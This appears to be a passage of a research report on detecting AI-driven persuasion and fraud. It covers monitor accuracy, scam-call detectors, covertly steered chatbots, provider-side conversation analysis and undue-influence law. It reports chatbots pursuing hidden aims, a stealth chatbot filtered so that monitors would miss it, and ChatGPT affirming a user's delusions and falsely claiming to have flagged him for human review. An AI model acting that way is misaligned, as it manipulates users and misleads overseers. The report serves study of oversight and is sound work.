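| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
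| Always "no change" | None | 15.7 |

Only GPT-4o clearly beat the program that never predicts a change. All four models did slightly better than that program on a measure that gives more weight to large errors, so their predictions had some value. But a monitor that estimated how far a person's view had moved would typically be wrong by about 14 points.

Averaging over many conversations would cancel out much of this error, but not the models' tendency to guess too high or too low. Llama overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average, while the real net change averaged only about 3.3 points. A company could still use these averages to compare two of its chatbots if the model misjudged both equally. Llama did not meet this condition, since its predictions were worse when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

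The detectors also had to match the size of the change in either direction, so a person who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's position counted as much as one who moved 20 points toward it. A fairer test would count only movement toward that position. Because individual changes varied widely around that small average (an SD of about 22 points), much of the movement may also have been noise, such as careless answers, which no detector can predict.

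Finally, GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's messages and also produced all the detector scores. A different model might detect more. Two trained people rated how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden aim in 17 of the conversations. Their ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 when it had a hidden aim and 1.4 when it didn't, while a language model's averaged 2.2 and 1.2. The human raters may have known what kind of aim to look for, but the result suggests that the transcripts contain more evidence of a hidden aim than GPT-4o's scores capture.

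These objections narrow the case against tactic scores, but it is still fairly strong. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error on each correlation is only about 0.06, so scores of this kind, at least from GPT-4o, are almost no help in judging how far a particular person moved. This fits the Google DeepMind experiments, in which over three times as many manipulative replies produced about the same behavior. The hidden aim did matter, since people whose chatbot had a harmful aim had twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief. The evidence that language models can detect the effects of persuasion, rather than its tactics, is much weaker.

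A monitor can more easily track what people say about their own position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a program that tracked whether each speaker's stance had changed matched a researcher's labels 90% of the time. A second program, which looked for persuasion strategies, caught nearly all of them, but 67 of its 167 flags were wrong. But people's self-reported opinions hardly changed in these debates, so a program could follow every concession in a transcript and still be wrong about what the person believed.

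Shen and colleagues argue that finding deceptive language or unethical tactics is still worthwhile. A company may want to stop its chatbot from frightening customers whether or not the fear changes their minds.

### Honest facts and misleading facts

Tactic detectors are particularly weak at judging arguments made of facts. Suppose two chatbots recommend a heat pump, and both tell the user that it cuts the average heating bill by £300 a year, works at −15°C and qualifies for a government grant. One chatbot's £300 figure comes from houses like the user's, while the other's comes from houses that got new insulation at the same time. The second chatbot has instructions not to mention the insulation. The two messages are identical, so a detector that has only the text must give them the same score.

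That score would probably be low. Neither message contains guilt, fear or flattery, and the seven tactics in ChatbotManip don't include omitting information. Yet facts and evidence were among the most effective ways for a chatbot to persuade people in the political experiments, and even mostly true statements raised belief in conspiracy theories. A detector that looks for emotional pressure could therefore miss some of the most effective persuasion, whether it is honest or misleading.

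Fact-checking would help with invented figures. A program can check claims much faster than a person, and an operator might reasonably suspect a chatbot that keeps getting facts wrong in its owner's favor. But every figure in the heat pump message is true, so the checker would have to find the original study and identify which houses it covered.

*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) provides a collection of conversations labelled for information manipulation, based on both their words and evidence about their context. A language model assigned the labels, and people rechecked a sample of 100, so a detector trained on the collection would mostly learn to reproduce that model's judgments. An outside monitor would also need to obtain evidence about the context of each new conversation.

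Fact-checking probably wouldn't reveal how much someone's views had changed. The near-zero correlation for truthfulness suggests this, although a model rating a transcript for truthfulness isn't the same as looking up each claim. In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in people's views, so even a perfect fact-checker might learn little about the size of the change.

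Counting claims looks more promising, because groups of persuaders who made more claims tended to have larger effects. But a count could predict group averages well and still be a poor guide to one person. A monitor also can't use it to distinguish a swindler from a doctor who carefully explains the evidence for a treatment. A regulator might use claim counts to decide which chatbots to examine more closely, but would need other evidence to show wrongdoing.

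### Flagging a scam before the call ends

The detectors above mostly judge finished conversations, which is too late for someone about to send money. Research on phone scams has made more progress on early warnings, partly because scammers are predictable. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) examined 341 calls in which volunteers kept scammers talking, and found that the scammers went through consistent stages, apparently following a script.

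In *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026) built a detector that works from a call's audio, without a transcript. It gives its first score after 10 seconds and a new one every 2 seconds. They tested it on 320 artificial calls, half of them scams, which a text-to-speech program had read from written dialogues.

| Audio heard | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.953 | 0.86 |
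| 20 seconds | 0.984 | 0.93 |
| 40 seconds | 0.990 | 0.95 |
| 60 seconds | 0.996 | 0.97 |

The detector reached most of its accuracy after 20 seconds, but the artificial calls were probably too easy. A program given only each call's length reached an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers combined three versions of it. A detector given only 10 seconds of audio can't use the call's length, but the result shows that the artificial scams differed from the innocent calls in ways that real scams may not. On a larger collection of Mandarin calls, the detector was right only 71% of the time after up to a minute of audio, compared with 53% for calling everything a scam.

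Ten seconds of speech is only about 25 words. The average AI reply in the debater experiments was as long as about two minutes of speech, so a chat detector has plenty of text to work with after a single turn. But that text may not contain an obvious warning sign. A caller who claims to be from the tax office and mentions an arrest warrant has already shown strong signs of a scam, while a chatbot's opening argument about a pension fund may look just like good advice.

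*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the hidden-aim experiment) tested how well language models detect fraud while a call is still in progress. The researchers gave five models transcripts of Chinese phone calls and asked them to label each call "fraud" or "safe" after every turn. The models caught at least 98% of the scams. On real calls, 94% to 100% of their flags were correct.

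The harder test used artificial calls in which even the innocent ones contained suspicious words. For four of the five models, only 70% to 77% of flags were correct, which works out to false alarms on roughly 30% to 40% of the innocent calls. When models judged the same calls once the calls had ended, at least 95% of flags were correct.

In one example, a customer phoned to rebook a flight, and the detector flagged the call at the 15th message because the agent mentioned a payment. The rest of the conversation showed that the payment was an ordinary change fee. A monitor that checks after every turn has many chances to make such a mistake, and if it has already warned the customer, a better verdict at the end of the call won't undo the interruption.

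Allowing the models to answer "uncertain" reduced this problem. The share of flags that were correct rose from 70% to 83% for GLM4 and from 70% to 85% for ERNIE, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. In the flight call, the detector gave no verdict until the 28th and last message, when it correctly labeled the call safe. But the share of scams caught fell to between 90% and 98%, and warnings could arrive later.

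*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a system for customer-service chats that similarly waits through the greetings and identity checks, and gives a verdict once telling evidence appears, which may take several turns. Customers in these chats are describing from memory something that happened to them, so the scam began before the detector started work.

### When three turns are too many

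When views move early, as they seem to do in conversations with AI, more of the change happens while a detector waits for more evidence. In an invented example, a chatbot moves people by 20 points on average over six turns, with 9 points in the first turn, 7 in the second and 2 in the third. The detector becomes more accurate as it sees more text. Its warning stops further movement but doesn't reverse what has already happened.

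| Detector decides after | Movement so far | Movement left to prevent | Hit rate | Movement prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 9 points | 11 points | 60% | 6.6 points |
| Turn 2 | 16 points | 4 points | 80% | 3.2 points |
| Turn 3 | 18 points | 2 points | 90% | 1.8 points |

The detector that classifies a conversation after three turns catches nine in ten of the manipulative ones but prevents only 9% of the change in people's beliefs (1.8 of 20 points). One that classifies after a single turn catches six in ten but prevents 33% of the change. The faster detector would probably also raise more false alarms, so an operator might still prefer the slower one.

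If the aim is to prevent a payment, the warning can come later. Suppose the chatbot asks for money in the sixth turn. At the pace of the debater experiments, the third turn ends about seven minutes into the conversation and the sixth about seven minutes after that. A warning after three turns would reach 90% of the people at risk before they had paid, compared with 60% for a warning after one turn. Some would ignore the later warning because the chatbot had already convinced them, so the bank might also need to delay the payment.

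## Monitoring in the world: platforms, auditors, banks and forums

Researchers who test detectors usually have whole dialogues and labels to check the detectors' verdicts against. Monitors outside research tend to have less information. A forum's moderators read comments, an outside auditor reads a chatbot's answers to test questions, and a bank mostly sees payments. The company that runs a chatbot can read entire conversations, but doing so takes away some of its users' privacy.

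### AI accounts on a forum

The Zurich researchers' secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView also tested, unintentionally, whether a well-moderated forum would notice AI persuaders. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that they posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, but its moderators learned about the accounts only when the researchers told them. The moderators informed members in late April 2025, about five months after the first comments, in a message quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

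In a draft paper, the researchers said no member had ever raised a concern that AI was writing the comments. The researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them to keep out anything harmful, which probably also removed any that sounded odd.

Reddit's software did better than its users at detecting the accounts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people without telling the account holder. That leaves 13, the number of accounts given in Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

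The filters therefore caught 62% of the accounts, but this doesn't show that they detected AI writing or persuasion. Spam filters generally rely on information about the account, such as its age and how often it posts. The accounts may also have posted many comments before the filters acted.

The bans didn't lead anyone to the experiment either. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about it beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. Comparing the 21 banned accounts might have revealed that they were connected, but a filter that silently removes accounts one at a time doesn't prompt anyone to compare them.

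Reddit then banned all the accounts, threatened legal action and promised to improve its detection of fake content. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university began investigating and that the researchers decided not to publish their results. News of the experiment came weeks or months after the accounts had changed some members' views.

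Moderators could catch more AI accounts by acting on suspicion, but they would also ban many real people. The students who read Turing-test transcripts mistook people for machines 42% of the time. Reading public comments intrudes little on members' privacy. Asking everyone to prove their identity would be more effective, but it would end the anonymity that lets people test an unpopular opinion in public.

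### Auditing a chatbot's answers

Grok's claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa were much easier to notice, because they appeared in replies about unrelated subjects. Many of the replies were also public posts on the social network X, so people could see that others were getting the same strange answers. Users spotted the claims within a day, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions.

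Subtler steering may never produce a strange answer. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot could influence people by emphasizing some sources or arguments over others. Each reply might be defensible, and the bias would show only across many replies.

An auditor can look for such a pattern by sending a chatbot large numbers of test questions. One common method is to ask separately for the case for and the case against a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, then compare the length and quality of the answers and how readily the chatbot complied. Another is to ask about everyday matters and count how often the chatbot brings up a political subject.

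Suppose an ordinary chatbot mentions a policy in 1% of conversations about household budgets, and a steered version mentions it in 3%. A user who has 20 such conversations with the steered version would probably hear about the policy once at most, and would have no reason to be suspicious. A relative reading over the user's shoulder would have no ordinary version to compare it with. An auditor could compare the two, but would need roughly 800 conversations with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A program could complete them in an afternoon.

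An outside auditor would have difficulty getting the unsteered version. The auditor could compare the chatbot with last month's version or a competitor's, but those would also differ for reasons unrelated to steering. The auditor's test accounts also lack a real user's history. A chatbot that argued against whatever each user already believed, as in the stealth experiment, could look balanced on average. To catch it, an auditor would have to pose as people with opposing views and compare the answers.

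A company could also run a detector on its own chatbot to avoid getting caught. Velez and colleagues did something similar to keep their stealth chatbot sounding natural. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each mention of basic income sounded forced, and if a forced mention was in the last paragraph of a reply, they deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

Audits pose almost no privacy risk, because the auditor writes the questions. False alarms also do fairly little harm, because the accused party is a company that can dispute the result and ask for a repeat test. The delay in detecting a change depends on how often the auditor runs the test. Monthly audits would detect a change about two weeks after it began, on average, which could be too late if it came in the last week of an election campaign.

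### Reading conversations at scale

A chatbot's provider can examine both what real users wrote and what the chatbot answered. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values, which they call disempowerment potential. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. They weren't looking for a hidden aim in the chatbot.

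A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000 (7%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Some scales covered the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, and others covered conditions that might make a person easier to influence, such as emotional attachment to the AI or a personal crisis.

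When the potential for harm was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened. For example, a user might return to say they instantly regretted sending a message the AI had written for them.

| What the model found | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
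| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had made a distorted value judgment | None |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that, even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 1,600 reviewers working eight hours a day.

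The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A provider that focused on personal conversations would therefore get more useful flags for the same effort, but it would be reading what people most want to keep private.

### How reliable are the ratings?

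To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 matched these labels exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

Neither figure shows how many of the conversations rated severe were actually severe. The researchers sensibly added extra severe cases to the test, because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. But combining all the levels into one accuracy figure hides the error rate for severe cases, which are the rarest and most important. In a separate test, the small model that did the initial screening also missed about 12% of conversations rated moderate or severe.

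Some mistakes were easy to recognize. One scale was meant to find users who treated the AI as a master or a sovereign authority, but it also picked up users who made the AI call *them* "Master". An error like that slightly distorts a percentage in a statistical study, but it would affect an individual user if the company used the same ratings to interrupt users or restrict their accounts.

Sharma and colleagues describe the method as suitable for a broad picture rather than precise estimates. The initial screening also discarded conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so the results provide little evidence about fraudsters who use an AI to persuade somebody else.

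### What a transcript leaves out

Even a provider sees only part of what happens to its users. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could link a worrying exchange to a harmful action only if the user mentioned the action in the same conversation. They think the true rates of harm are probably higher than the ones they measured.

User ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate collection of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Approval was well below average where the signs pointed to a distorted judgment or action, often because the user expressed regret. Complaints can therefore help a provider find advice that people came to regret, but are a poor way to find false beliefs, because people who hold them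 tend to approve of the conversation.

Most of the distortion came from the chatbot enthusiastically confirming what users already suspected. Users then asked for more confirmation and built on the answers. The chatbot rarely invented facts, and a detector that looked for lies, threats or a hidden aim would find little in such an exchange. Someone looking for a persuader might even conclude that the user was leading the chatbot.

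In most of these conversations with the potential for distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, for example to include more people or events. That gives a monitor more time than it has in a ten-minute sales pitch, but the early messages, when a warning would be most useful, are the least alarming.

Providers can detect trends that no single conversation would reveal. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025 and increased sharply around June. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. They published the finding in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp increase.

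A provider can also read the reasoning a model writes while working out an answer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this signal is becoming less dependable.

### Three weeks with one user

A provider's tools are of little use if nobody acts on the results. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. He also came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger and its fate depended on him. The conversation took about 300 hours over about three weeks and ran to more than a million words, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

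*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes how Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and tested a sample of 200 messages. He used classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. The technology news site Futurism reports that the classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

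Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety process. It isn't clear whether OpenAI was running them on users' conversations at the time.

The percentages are striking, but Adler already knew how the conversation had ended when he tested it. The classifiers' scores for ordinary users matter just as much, because if that version of ChatGPT agreed with nearly everyone, a high score would have shown that the model was too agreeable without showing that Brooks was in trouble. OpenAI could still have used that finding to correct the model for everyone without identifying any individual.

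A program could also have used a much simpler signal, the time spent. Three hundred hours in three weeks is about 14 hours a day, which a program could have flagged without reading the conversations. Some people with very long sessions are writing novels or debugging software, so this signal would also raise false alarms, but suggesting a break to someone who doesn't need one does little harm.

Brooks himself contacted OpenAI's support team several times, describing the psychological harm and including extracts from the conversation. Adler found that the replies were mostly generic, and that some offered advice about personalization settings. Brooks also confronted ChatGPT, which falsely told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review. Adler found these claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained the ability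 to do this, and the company confirmed that it hadn't.

Like the fake video call at Arup, the false report offered reassurance from the source of the problem. A second channel did more good, as a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks break free of the delusion.

OpenAI had received a similar warning earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 the company's leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from users who believed that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and was explaining deep truths about the universe. As at Cloudflare and Twitter, some of the first people to reveal the problem were those it affected, although these users were delighted rather than suspicious.

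OpenAI responded to Adler's findings by saying that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports OpenAI's published estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. The estimate counts people who show signs of a crisis whether or not the chatbot contributed to it, and outsiders can't check the figures without access to the conversations.

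### The price of reading private conversations

Sharma and colleagues protected users' privacy by having AI models read the conversations. The models wrote short descriptions of them, grouped similar ones and summarized each group, so the published study contains no raw conversations. This approach can show a company that its chatbot has a problem, but to help an affected user, the company has to link a flagged conversation to an account, and someone may have to read the messages.

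Some users object even to automated reading. Against Behavioral Surveillance (2026), an anonymous campaign website, opposes classifiers that sort people by psychological and emotional patterns, and argues that this research treats the user as the risk. It also encourages people to complain to their state attorneys general. People who know that a company checks their messages for signs of a crisis may stop mentioning one. Monitors would then have fewer signs to detect, and these people would lose a place to talk about what they are going through.

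The benefit to a flagged user is also uncertain. Researchers at Stanford developed a tool that can search chat logs for patterns common in delusional conversations, such as a chatbot professing romantic attachment or misrepresenting itself as sentient. But many of the people whose conversations they studied went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, so the researchers think giving out a crisis line number may not be enough. They suggest that trained crisis responders could review the flagged conversations. That might help more, but it would mean showing strangers some of the most private messages a person has written.

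### Payments and phone calls

A bank usually knows nothing about the conversation that led to a payment. It can see the amount, the recipient and how both compare with the customer's habits, but a first transfer of £20,000 to a fraudster may look the same as one to a builder. The bank's advantage is that it has a chance to intervene just before the money leaves, however many weeks the persuasion took. In some countries it can hold a suspicious payment while someone checks it.

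Holding suspicious payments delays innocent customers. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank catches 70% of the fraud by holding the most suspicious 1% of payments. It would delay about 140 genuine payments for every fraud it stopped. Most of those customers would lose only some time, but one might miss the deadline for buying a house. The bank already has the payment records, so checking them intrudes little on privacy, but asking customers whom they have been talking to intrudes more.

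A warning on the payment screen is less disruptive than a delay but easier to defeat, because the fraudster may still be on the phone and can tell the customer to expect a routine warning. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people beforehand that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference to how much their beliefs changed. A trained employee can do more than a fixed warning by asking questions the fraudster hasn't prepared the customer for or suggesting a call to a relative.

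To find out whether warnings or staff training work, a bank would have to introduce them for randomly chosen customers or branches, then count both the fraud prevented and the genuine payments delayed. A rise in reports from trained staff wouldn't be enough, because it could mean that they had learned to recognize fraud or only that they had become more suspicious, as the language models did when researchers gave them a different theory of deception.

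A phone can intervene earlier than a bank because it has access to the conversation. Some phones now run scam detectors that analyze a call as it happens and warn the user before any payment. In principle, the warning could come within seconds, but the detector that judged artificial calls that quickly was right only 71% of the time on the larger Mandarin collection. Someone who takes five calls a day takes about 1,800 a year, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent calls would interrupt about 18 of them. After a few false alarms, many people would probably start to ignore the warnings.

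A detector that runs on the phone doesn't have to send audio to a company's servers, which removes much of the privacy risk, though the other caller may not have agreed to the analysis. Keeping the audio on the phone also makes independent testing harder, because outsiders can't measure the false-alarm rate on real calls that nobody recorded. They would have to recruit volunteers willing to share their calls, or stage calls that may be easier to classify than real ones. Scammers can test the detector more easily by buying the same phone and rehearsing a script until no warning appears.

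## Legal tests for undue influence

A court that examines a suspicious gift or will is also an outside monitor, but it usually starts work years after the conversation. If the dispute is over a will, the person whose mind may have changed is dead. The doctrine of undue influence lets judges set aside a transaction if one person's pressure or dominance replaced another's free judgment, and they have been deciding such cases for more than two centuries. They seldom have a record of what people said in private, so their tests rely heavily on facts an outsider can establish, such as who trusted whom, how large the gift was and whether anyone independent gave advice.

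### Pressure and abused trust

The leading modern account of the English rules is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which covered eight appeals involving wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls described two broad forms of undue influence. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of someone's trust or dependence. This second form may involve no threat and hardly any argument, because people who trust an adviser completely may do whatever the adviser suggests.

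A claimant alleging "actual" undue influence must prove the pressure directly. A claimant relying on "presumed" undue influence must instead prove that they placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court will then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is the classic example. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood and gave almost all her property to its head, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules demanded obedience and forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. The judges thought the gifts open to challenge, but she lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue. Lord Justice Lindley explained that a recipient doesn't have to justify a small gift, but does have to justify one too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives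 to explain. Lord Nicholls pointed out in *Etridge* that without that limit, the law would presume that every child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence.

The law presumes influence in some relationships, including those between doctor and patient or solicitor and client. It makes no such presumption between spouses, because large gifts between them are normal.

Both facts can be present without a single manipulative sentence. A detector that read only the transcript could therefore miss them, while a relative who knew about the friendship and the gift might recognize them at once. Proof that the giver received independent advice can help the recipient, but it isn't conclusive. The House of Lords recognized that a person may fully understand a gift and still be acting under someone else's influence.

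### A monitoring duty without the conversation

English law also requires banks to guard against undue influence in conversations they never hear. In a typical case, a bank lending to a husband's business wants his wife to guarantee the loan with her share of their home. He may have bullied or misled her in private. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), the House of Lords decided that the bank can lose its security if he did so and the bank did not take reasonable steps to protect her.

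*Etridge* turned this into a set procedure. A bank is "put on inquiry" whenever one person guarantees another's debts and their relationship isn't commercial. It doesn't have to find out how much they trust each other. If a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts, the bank must write directly to her, explain why it wants a solicitor to advise her, and ask her to choose one. It must send the solicitor the details of the loan and the husband's debts, along with any reason to suspect that he has misled or pressured her. It must then wait for the solicitor's written confirmation that she has had the documents and their risks explained.

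The solicitor meets the wife without her husband, tells her that she could lose her home and that the decision is hers, and asks whether she wants to go ahead. She can go ahead even if the solicitor thinks it unwise.

A bank that is "put on inquiry" does not have to investigate whether a husband has pressured his wife. Lord Nicholls thought such an investigation neither desirable nor practicable, because many wives would resent the questions and solicitors would usually lack the information to reach a reliable answer. The steps the bank takes instead are meant to make undue influence less likely, whether or not anyone detects it.

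This approach can work even with a very high false-alarm rate. Suppose 1 guarantee in 100 results from undue influence, and each meeting with a solicitor costs £300. The rule flags all 100 guarantees, so 99 flags are false alarms, and the meetings cost £30,000. If the advice prevented half of the bad guarantees, the cost would be £60,000 per bad guarantee prevented. That could be reasonable when a family home is at stake. A bank that refused the loan after every flag would have to stop this kind of lending.

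The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) kept a simple test for when a bank must be on its guard against undue influence. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner, Mr Bishop, took out a joint loan of £384,000, including £39,500 to pay off his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that Bishop had used undue influence, but three lower courts held that the bank had no reason to be on its guard because it was lending to both of them.

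The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. A lender is put on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a joint, non-commercial loan pays off one borrower's own debts. Here that part was about 10%. Lady Simler rejected a test that weighed the circumstances of each loan, because the lender should only have to read the loan's terms, not judge the risk in a particular relationship. The case also shows why the borrower's account of a loan is a poor basis for a test. Bishop had told the bank that the money would help buy a property to rent out, but he used part of it to pay his former wife.

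The rule protects people better against deception than against coercion. Lord Bingham thought that proper advice would virtually eliminate the risk that a wife had been misled, but only reduce the risk that her husband had coerced her. A frightened wife can listen to a solicitor and sign anyway. The wives' lawyers in *Etridge* called the existing system of advice a charade, and Lord Nicholls found the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. Court cases can't show how often good advice changes a decision, because a wife who decides not to sign has no guarantee to dispute.

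### Wills, where persuasion is allowed

English law tolerates more persuasion over a will than over a gift made during someone's lifetime. According to Ashfords' *A first look at the recommendations in the Law Commission report 2025*, the law doesn't presume undue influence over a will, so whoever challenges the will has to prove it. They also have to show coercion. Judges still quote a nineteenth-century formula that the person making the will "may be led but not driven". For example, a daughter can appeal to her mother's affection or gratitude, but she can't wear her mother down until she gives in for the sake of peace and quiet.

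The Court of Appeal's decision in *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Anna Rea, who was in her eighties and used a wheelchair, left her London house to her daughter Rita, who had cared for her since 2009. Her previous will, from 1986, had divided everything equally among her four children. Her three sons challenged the new will.

| Who judged | Evidence they had | Conclusion |
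|---|---|---|
| Solicitor, 2015 | Two meetings with Anna, one without Rita | No reason to suspect coercion |
| Family doctor, 2015 | An appointment at which he asked about pressure | No pressure |
| Deputy Master Arkush, 2019 | A three-day trial | Will valid |
| Judge Hodge, 2023 | A four-day retrial | Undue influence |
| Court of Appeal, 2024 | Appeal from the retrial | Will valid |

The retrial took place because the deputy master had wrongly restricted the questions that the sons' side could put to Rita. Judge Hodge accepted that the solicitor and doctor were honest, but thought they had done too little to rule out pressure. He relied on Anna's frailty and dependence, Rita's part in arranging the will, its timing and its secrecy. Two of the sons had stopped helping with Anna's care only days before she gave her instructions. He also disbelieved Rita's account of how her mother came to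 change her will.

Lord Justice Newey wrote in the appeal that undue influence must be more probable than any other explanation. An obvious alternative in this case was that the mother wanted to reward six years of care. He added that judges can often start from the view that undue influence is inherently improbable, because people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection or persuasion than on coercion.

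This is a base-rate argument. Newey quoted an earlier judge's example that showing an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness takes stronger evidence than showing it was an Alsatian dog. The same evidence for a lioness would be more convincing if the animal had been seen next to an open cage at the zoo.

The facts of *Rea* are not unusual. Mondaq's *A high bar for establishing undue influence in relation to wills* compares the 2023 retrial with *Copley v Winter*. In both cases, a carer had arranged a frail person's meetings with their solicitor and the judge disbelieved some of the carer's evidence, but only one of the judges found undue influence.

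These disagreements show that professionals can examine much the same events closely, and question the people involved, without agreeing on whether persuasion became coercion. They don't provide an error rate for judges, because people mostly litigate the difficult cases, the evidence differed between the two *Rea* trials, and the Court of Appeal had read the earlier judgment.

Isolation can make a case of undue influence clearer. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a will that a Mrs Jones signed without a lawyer or doctor involved. Her daughter Ceri denied helping to prepare it, despite evidence that she had, and distanced Mrs Jones from family, friends, social workers and the police. The judge set the will aside.

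The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, thinks undue influence is too difficult to prove because it often happens in private. Its *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* proposes letting courts infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The alleged influencer would then have to answer the suspicion, as Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025) explains. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament on June 30, 2026, that the government was still considering the report.

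### California's seven signs and four factors

California courts have a more concrete list of warning signs, from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). On June 10, 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He signed his resignation the next day. He said that the superintendent and the principal had come to his apartment when he hadn't slept for about 40 hours. According to him, they said that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest unless he resigned immediately.

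The judges held that these allegations, if true, could amount to undue influence, and allowed his case to continue. They said that excessive persuasion usually involves several of these signs:

- discussing the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting that the person finish it at once
- stressing the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
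- the absence of independent advisers
- saying that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser

Four of the seven factors in *Odorizzi* concern haste or the lack of advice. Bank clerks and relatives can observe some of them without judging whether an argument is fair. Defendants in *Campbell v. Campbell* (2013) argued that a court must find all seven, according to the legal research service Alexi, but the wording of *Odorizzi* doesn't support that. The list fits a sudden confrontation better than a slow approach like the fake recruitment at Binance.

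A California law that took effect in 2014 covers slower influence too. Public.Law's *CA Welf and Inst Code Section 15610.70* gives its definition, "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". Judges have to consider four factors:

| Factor | Examples in the statute |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, emotional distress, isolation, dependency |
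| Apparent authority of the influencer | Being a family member, carer, lawyer or expert |
| Actions or tactics | Controlling access to other people or information, using affection, haste or secrecy |
| Fairness of the result | A break with earlier intentions, or a gift out of proportion to the relationship |

In their training slides *Undue Influence*, Quinn and Heisler (2019) explain that no factor counts more than another and that a judge can find undue influence without all four. But an unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*. A monitor that saw only a surprising payment would therefore have only part of the necessary evidence.

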